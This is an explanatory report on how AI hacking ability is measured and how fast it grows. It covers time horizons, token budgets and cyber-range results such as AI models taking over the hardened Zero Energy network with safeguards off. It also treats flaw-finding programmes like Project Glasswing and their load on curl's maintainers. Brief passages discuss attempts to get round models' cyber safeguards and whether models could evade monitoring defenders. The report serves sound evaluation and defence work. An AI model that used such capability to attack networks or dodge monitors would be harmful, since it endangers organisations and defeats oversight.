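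An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings. With METR's doubling time of 4.2 months, it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. The effect on the trend may be larger if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Those experts would have finished sooner than typical experts, making recent models' horizons look too short and progress look too slow.

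### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers keep tests affordable and comparable by setting a token budget, which limits how many tokens a model may process in one attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons.

Two million tokens is a small budget for a recent model. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, progress between models would take ten months to produce the same gain.

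Until late 2025, extra tokens made less difference, because models tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments, run with the security firm Irregular, in which newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate study of attacks on simulated networks, also found no plateau in performance as the budget grew.

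A fixed token cap therefore understates what the best models can do. It probably understates the speed of progress too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI keeps the cap because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The cap makes less sense as a limit on real attackers because large token budgets are inexpensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. It has an advantage over the time horizon for judging danger because analysts can compare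 it directly with what an attacker stands to gain, though it leaves out the consequences of getting caught.

### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when the best models score about as high as the test allows, which can be well below 100%. One test in Epoch AI's index, ExploitGym, uses 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them could lead to the outcome the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks.

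A nearly saturated test can show that a model is strong but can't measure how strong it is. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can hardly distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon. METR had the same problem measuring software engineering ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about fifteen months of progress at METR's recent rate.

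In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. Even with such a wide interval, 12 hours was well above the roughly five hours METR had measured for the previous leader, Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking test within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered the tests useless. Slater sells AI hacking services, so he has some interest in saying this, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

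Neither AISI nor Lyptus seems to have published a new doubling time for hacking since the spring. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers skills relevant to AI research rather than hacking, and also reports that these skills are getting harder to measure.

The best evidence from the second half of 2026 is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). This is strong evidence that progress has continued since April, and it makes a sudden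 stall after Mythos Preview very unlikely. But these results can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because they don't show how far the old model was below the required level or how far the new ones are above it.

Harder tests would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. Fourteen tasks that each take an expert a month would need fourteen months of expert work, even if only one person attempted each. Hiring several experts at once would get the work done sooner but would not make it less expensive. Realistic tests also need people or systems defending the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, consider this necessary now that simpler settings are too easy for models, but warn that such tests cost far more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

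## Tests in which AI attacks whole networks

Time horizons for hacking come mostly from self-contained tasks. Taking over an organisation's network means doing many such tasks in a workable order, and testers measure that ability on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack or defence. In April 2026 the best model completed a weakly defended range in three attempts out of ten. By November two OpenAI models could take over a much better protected network every time, although nobody tried to stop them.

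### What a range adds to a puzzle

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the standard hacking puzzle, the tester hides a string of text (the flag) on a vulnerable server, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. A program can mark the answer instantly, which is useful when testers get only a short time with a model before its release. But as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), these puzzles leave out much of what makes a real network difficult. They run almost entirely on Linux servers, while offices also run Windows. Every machine is usually visible from every other, so there is little to explore, and there are hardly any false leads or monitoring systems. Competition designers leave out the work of mapping an unfamiliar network because it is slow and dull, but Ghanem particularly wanted to see how models handled it.

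On a cyber range, the model has to work out which machines exist and choose where to go next. It may find something on one machine that becomes useful only hours later on another, and it has to backtrack when a promising approach fails. Testers can count the steps it completes, so they can measure its progress even when the attempt fails.

Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing each one separately. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry, it will finish 32 steps in a row only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If it notices each failure and gets one more independent try, it will succeed at each step 99% of the time and finish all 32 about 72% of the time. Real steps aren't equally hard, and a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. Still, this is why recovering from errors matters so much on a range, and why a modest improvement can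 take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has 20 machines in four sections, according to gentic.news. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to full takeover, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. A person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

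An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven incomplete attempts still averaged about 18 steps, and an attacker who wanted less than full takeover might not have needed the remaining steps. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

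In May AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI identifies as the version that selected organisations received for defensive work. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time.

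The second range, Cooling Tower, shows improvement more clearly. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Slashdot describes the goal as disrupting a power plant's control software. The early version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). This is some evidence that AI could reach the controls of a poorly defended plant, though not that serious damage would follow.

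Neither range had active defenders or penalised the models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. The fictional town council with one part-time technician fits that description well, except that it is not a company.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to find out whether models could take over a well-protected network. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate systems, network management and research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections include a separate computer for the most sensitive administrative work, signed or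 encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy has no planted route to compromise. When designers plant a route, they know that a solution exists, so the model is partly solving a puzzle they set. Without a planted route, a success means that the model found a weakness the designers hadn't meant to leave, but a failure is hard to interpret because the network might have no way in.

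AISI told the models only the goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area. The results were far more consistent than on the earlier ranges:

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
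| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

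The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before. This makes it harder to argue that AI attackers only repeat techniques they have read about, and that blocking every known technique therefore keeps a defender safe from them.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about 5% of the time. But the runs may all have exploited the same oversight by the network's designers. One run on each of twelve different networks would be much better evidence of how often these models could defeat good protection.

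### Five hours or fifteen

AISI's technical report gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra to beat the test. The five hours reported in many headlines was the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares making a test with passing it, so it doesn't show how much faster AI is than human attackers.

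The median time is a better estimate of how long one run would take. The fastest time would matter more to an attacker who ran twelve copies at once and stopped when the first succeeded. At roughly $10 per copy per hour, about what AISI's runs cost, that attacker would spend around $600 over five hours and might then be in control of the network. But twelve copies would be easier to notice than one on a monitored network.

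GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and in that time the cost of taking over this network fell by about 60%. The saving matters most to an attacker who wants to try hundreds of ordinary targets.

AISI's 2.5-million-token cap for measuring time horizons would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about 3% of the way through.

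### Conditions that made the test easier

AISI misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore weak evidence that either model could have broken in from outside.

These results are still good evidence of what a model can do once inside a network, and real intruders often get that far with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI deliberately designed its ranges to assume initial access. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, and AISI made this one despite expert help. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

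AISI had also turned off a group of built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. With these on, the models might have taken longer or failed, and the published runs don't show which. The systems' updates dated from before September 2026, so a fully updated network would have had fewer known flaws in November. Being a few months behind on updates is fairly realistic, though. The law firm that never patches its forgotten copy of Ferry, the fictional file-transfer program, would be further behind.

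The goal was also narrow, because a run counted as a success once the model gained administrative control. The model didn't have to copy the research, keep its access for weeks or shut anything down. Administrative control would make much of that easier, but copying large amounts of data or stopping a service also gives defenders new chances to notice the attack.

The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result is still a valid measure of ability, but a member of the public couldn't expect the same from the released model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't give the chance of completing an attack, because a long attack would need many successful requests and OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse. An attacker who stole the model, or had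 an equally capable open-weight one, would not face those obstacles.

### Conditions that held the models back

AISI says people should read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker could. AISI also thinks larger budgets, a person steering the model, or better scaffolding (the software that manages a model's tools and keeps track of its work) could improve the results.

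A separate test suggests that scaffolding can make a large difference. The American defence contractor Booz Allen scored models on their actions in a live environment, using network traffic and system logs instead of the models' own accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos led with 80. But the ranking no longer held when Booz Allen paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive attack software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A model's weak score on its own is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could do little with it.

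The small size of Zero Energy could have helped or hindered the models. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. A larger network would have taken longer to explore but would have offered more ways in. For a typical untidy network, the extra ways in probably matter more, since a model can explore for days at little cost. Real users might have noticed something odd, or the model might have deceived one of them. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, so the models' success doesn't show how they would do against those services.

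### Results on other targets

The Booz Allen test also provides evidence on whether a model can break in from outside, which the misconfiguration left unclear. Given a stolen employee login, Mythos took administrative control on every attempt. It also broke in and took control without a login, which no other model did. This makes it less likely that the accidental foothold fully explains the Astra models' success, although Booz Allen's network may have been much easier to enter than Zero Energy.

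The Astra models do less well in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a suite called FrontierCyber, in which a model has to find new flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a set objective. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium challenges it reached 30%, up from 15%, and on hard ones 39%, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

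On another Irregular suite, which tests whether a model can complete a whole attack, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's results confirm the large jump between the two models, but also show that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy does not mean it can defeat every well-protected target.

OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating. The evidence for the second condition is fairly strong, since the models had only a goal and developed their own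 methods, but it comes from one target with some protections off. Irregular's FrontierCyber results are more relevant to the first condition, but they don't show that GPT-6 Astra meets it, because the model solved none of the elite challenges.

### When someone is watching

The most important difference between Zero Energy and a well-run bank is that Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or disconnect an infected computer. Its machines did have automatic protection. In April AISI had said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response. These runs had neither, so they don't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once defenders responded.

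Speed would matter much more on a monitored network. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each hour of spotting the intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then finish about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, it would finish about 20% of the time, and at 5 hours 18 minutes, about 57%. The 10% is invented, and a faster attack may also be easier to notice in any given hour. Still, the newer Astra model could be many times more dangerous on a monitored network, even though the two look equally good on an unmonitored one.

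The models had no reason to avoid detection, so their behaviour on Zero Energy may not show how stealthy they could be. Recordings of these runs could still help defenders. Ghanem noted that testers can study how an AI agent behaves on a range to learn how to detect the same behaviour on a real network.

Real security teams can miss intruders too. In one exercise, human testers working for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained deep control of networks at two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how often security teams miss intruders in general.

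Many smaller organisations have no such team, so Zero Energy's lack of responders is more realistic for them. If the council had protections as good as Zero Energy's, and an attack of GPT-6.2 Astra's median duration began at six on a Friday evening, it would be over by about half past nine on Saturday morning, two days before the technician was due back at work.

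## Finding flaws: whether defenders can exhaust the supply

Many attacks depend on a zero-day, a flaw that defenders have not found. If defenders found and fixed nearly every flaw in a program first, attackers would have few left to use. AI has made searching cheap enough for this to be a realistic aim for some software. But searching also helps attackers, who may gain more from it than defenders do until defenders have found most of the flaws.

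### Why attackers may gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. They start with a fixed number of flaws, N. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers keep only the flaws that defenders missed:

Attackers' zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

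If each side finds the same share p of the flaws, this becomes N × p × (1 − p). The table shows the results for 1,000 flaws spread across many programs and for ten flaws in a single program, such as the fictional file-transfer program Ferry.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers' zero-days, out of 1,000 flaws | Chance that attackers have at least one, in a program with ten flaws |
|---|---|---|
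| 5% | 48 | 39% |
| 20% | 160 | 83% |
| 50% | 250 | 94% |
| 80% | 160 | 83% |
| 95% | 48 | 39% |
| 99% | 10 | 9% |

At first, more searching by both sides gives attackers more zero-days, because defenders have probably missed whatever the attackers find. The number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls because defenders have already found most of what attackers find. Attackers have 48 zero-days when each side finds 5% of the flaws, and the number doesn't fall back to 48 until each side finds 95%.

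Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land war. A wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. Extending the wall along the whole border would much more than double its value.

The table runs from sparse searching at the top, where each side examines a small part of an enormous amount of code and seldom finds the same flaws as the other, to dense searching at the bottom, where both sides cover nearly everything. Searching stayed sparse for decades because skilled people were scarce. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, helped less than it might have because people have to set it up separately for each program. A language model can read almost any code with little preparation, so it could make searching dense for the first time.

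Extra searching by defenders achieves little when neither side has found many of the flaws. Suppose attackers have found 5% of the 1,000 flaws. If defenders double their share from 5% to 10%, the attackers' zero-days fall only from 48 to 45. But if attackers have found 95%, and defenders go from 95% to 97.5%, the attackers' zero-days halve, from 48 to 24. Finding the last few flaws therefore does the most good, though they are probably the hardest to find.

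### Overlap, unequal effort and new code

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions preserve the basic pattern but can greatly change the numbers.

If both sides run the same AI model over the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. For example, if 80% of the attackers' discoveries duplicate the defenders' and the rest are independent, attackers have 50 zero-days at the midpoint of the table instead of 250.

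Some evidence suggests that different searches often find the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on a different file, partly so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. Separate teams also find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, describes one in the encryption library OpenSSL that the start-up AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By November, duplicates made up about 22% of the findings that Anthropic had listed publicly, although some may duplicate each other rather than an outsider's discovery. Attackers can reduce their overlap with defenders by using a different tool or by concentrating on code that defenders have neglected.

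The two sides also rarely search equally hard. If attackers find a share a of the N flaws and defenders find a share d, attackers have N × a × (1 − d) zero-days. That is 40 if a is 20% and d is 80%, but 475 if a is 50% and d is 5%. Lohn points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and share what they learn, often automatically, which should raise d for widely used software. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the scaling result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Thousands of organisations have an interest in making OpenSSL safe, while perhaps only Ferry's maker will pay to search Ferry.

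Defenders never finish finding flaws because new code keeps adding more, but a thorough search keeps the number low. Suppose programmers add 200 flaws a year and defenders find half of all existing flaws each year. The number eventually settles at 400 before each year's search and 200 after it. If defenders find 90% a year, it settles at 222 before and 22 after.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result about attacks on AI systems, and the logic carries over to software. If the set of weaknesses is fixed, each has at least a probability ε of being found in every round, and repairs work and last, then defenders will eventually fix them all. With 1,000 weaknesses and an ε of 10%, about 100 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that all are fixed, and 20 rounds are enough if ε is 50%. If new weaknesses keep appearing, defenders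 can still fix each one eventually, but some may always remain.

AI may create more flaws as well as find more. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that AI introduced a security risk in about 44% of code-writing tasks in one set of tests, and that AI-written patches can also introduce new risks. The remedy is to search code for flaws before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues expect this to give defenders the advantage in the long run, after a possibly "tumultuous" transition.

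### What Project Glasswing found

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automatic flaw-finding before Mythos Preview existed. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters, and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could measure what share the systems found, which nobody can do for ordinary software. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the 54 were the combined result of seven systems.

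Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity ("severe") flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Epoch AI notes that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported completing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks with frontier models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, but said the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

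The Hacker News reports that by October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, with over 33,000 rated severe so far. Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be too high if the partners who answered had the most to report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

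Anthropic's separate search of open-source software is easier to check. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out the company's early figures, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
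| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The formula counts a flaw as fixed once it is found, but by November maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of everything on the list. The rest remain zero-days for any attacker who finds them. Anthropic attributes the gap between finding and fixing mainly to a shortage of people to check the findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

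VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, citing 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. But the 217 counts only entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, and the 37,966 includes many findings that maintainers could not have fixed because Anthropic had not yet sent them. The 12% is a fairer measure of how fast maintainers are fixing the flaws, though it is still low.

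VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, given the number of duplicates. The figure is high partly because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The share of reviewed findings that are both new and worth fixing must therefore be smaller.

Claude also seems to overrate the severity of flaws. In May, outside reviewers agreed that 62% of the open-source flaws Mythos Preview had rated severe were severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them severe, and the maintainers rated 51.3% severe. Maintainers know best how people use their software, so their figure is probably more accurate. If it holds for the whole list, there are still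 thousands of severe flaws.

Attackers have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. But these flaws had been reported, and usually fixed, by the time they became CVEs, so the figure does not show whether attackers could have used the thousands still waiting for review.

### Better models or more money

Published flaws rose sharply when Glasswing began. Epoch AI counted severe CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It expected the count to grow further, because flaws take time to enter the public record.

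But the organisations, or their suppliers of AI, were also spending much more on the search. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In August Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A 262% rise means 3.6 times as many flaws, so if spending on searches had tripled, each dollar would only have needed to find 1.2 times as many flaws to produce the rise. Nobody has published the change in spending, so the rise doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models.

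*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's claim doesn't settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws.

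In a fairer comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. A run of Mythos Preview may cost more, and the test rewards building exploits as well as finding flaws, but the results are still reasonable evidence that extra spending doesn't fully explain Mythos Preview's advantage. Epoch AI thinks that its advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, but the maintainers' ratings cast doubt on whether it judges severity better.

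Epoch AI's series for the 21 organisations ends in May. For all software, VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, more than twice the monthly rate in 2025. The spring rise therefore probably continued after May, although VulnCheck's count includes minor flaws and many more organisations. CVEs that credit Anthropic make up only 0.5% of the total. Anthropic's models probably don't account for most of the increase, even allowing for flaws that partners found with them and published under their own names.

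### An empty search result: the case of curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Few programs have had as much scrutiny, so it is a good place to look for signs that the supply of flaws is running out. In May 2026 Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything that Mythos Preview could have.

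Curl had far more flaws left than that result suggested. Stenberg's account of the result prompted a wave of research, according to AISLE (2026), and a curl release soon afterwards fixed a record 18 CVEs. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos was reporting no more flaws and that OpenAI's security tool listed none. AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and submitted 29 reports, six of which became CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). AISLE sells this service, but Stenberg (2026) confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* that its tools have led to 35 published curl CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

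*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in November a new Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, rating 44 of them low in severity and one medium. Of the 34 that were public when VulnCheck looked, curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet judged nine.

An empty result therefore shows only that one tool, used in one way, has stopped finding flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, Mythos, as Stenberg was using it in August, may have had no chance of discovering some flaws, however many times he ran it. Another system could find those flaws without being more capable overall. Defenders who want dense coverage should use several tools, because an attacker may use one they have not tried.

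### Whether most severe flaws are already gone

One optimistic guess is that Mythos Preview, along with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. The argument is that nobody had searched most of this code before, so Mythos Preview found the easy flaws, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did. The opposing view is that each generation of models will find flaws that the previous one could not recognise.

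Even if the guess is correct, attackers could still have plenty of zero-days. Suppose defenders find and fix 75% of 1,000 severe flaws, and attackers independently find 75%. Attackers then have 188 zero-days, about four times as many as if each side had found 5%. The number drops to 38 if 80% of the attackers' discoveries duplicate the defenders' and the rest are independent, or to 50 if attackers find only 20% of the flaws. The optimistic case therefore depends on a thorough search and either substantial overlap or much weaker attackers.

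Researchers could test the guess by searching the same version of the code again with later models. If the first search found 75% of the severe flaws, all later searches together can find at most a third as many as the first did. The limit is 43% of the first search's total if that search found 70% of the flaws, and 25% if it found 80%. A single new model that went well past these limits would refute the guess.

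Results from Firefox show how wrong such a guess could have been one model generation earlier. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Mozilla then fixed 271 that it found while testing Mythos Preview on a slightly later version. If all 271 were already present during the earlier search, Opus 4.6 found less than 8% of the combined total. This supports the view that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, but the second search may have been much bigger, and the 271 are not broken down by severity.

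Anthropic's open-source search shows no sign of running out of flaws either. Its list grew by about 3,100 between late May and early September, then by about 11,800 in the next eight weeks. But Anthropic was also adding projects, so many of the new findings may come from code that nobody had searched before, and most are unreviewed. The growth is therefore weaker evidence against the optimistic guess than it would be if the models had been searching the same code throughout.

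The idea that the most serious flaws run out first has better support. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had been fuzzed for years when Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. The several hundred runs involved cost roughly $10,000 and also found other flaws. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the 16-year-old flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. None of Anthropic's 45 claims of flaws in curl in November was rated above medium severity. Heavily searched code therefore still contains flaws, but they may be less useful to attackers.

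The 70–80% guess is plausible for severe flaws of familiar kinds in code that several tools have searched thoroughly. It is probably too high for everything that Mythos Preview reviewed, given how much AISLE found in curl after other tools had stopped. It does not apply to the many programs that nobody has searched with a strong model.

### The people who read the reports

Someone has to check each reported flaw, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe how the job has changed. Earlier AI-written reports were confident and polite but often cited functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. People sent them hoping for a reward, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

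Since then the reports have become much better, but this has not reduced maintainers' work. The reports are now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*), so maintainers can't ignore them without leaving users exposed. Many describe real bugs that are not security problems, and several people running the same tools often report the same bug. Checking a report takes hours or days, and a good report takes longer than a bad one. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

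According to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day. If each took four hours to check, that would be full-time work for five people. An attacker who runs the same tools can skip most of the results, but maintainers have to consider every report in case it describes a dangerous flaw.

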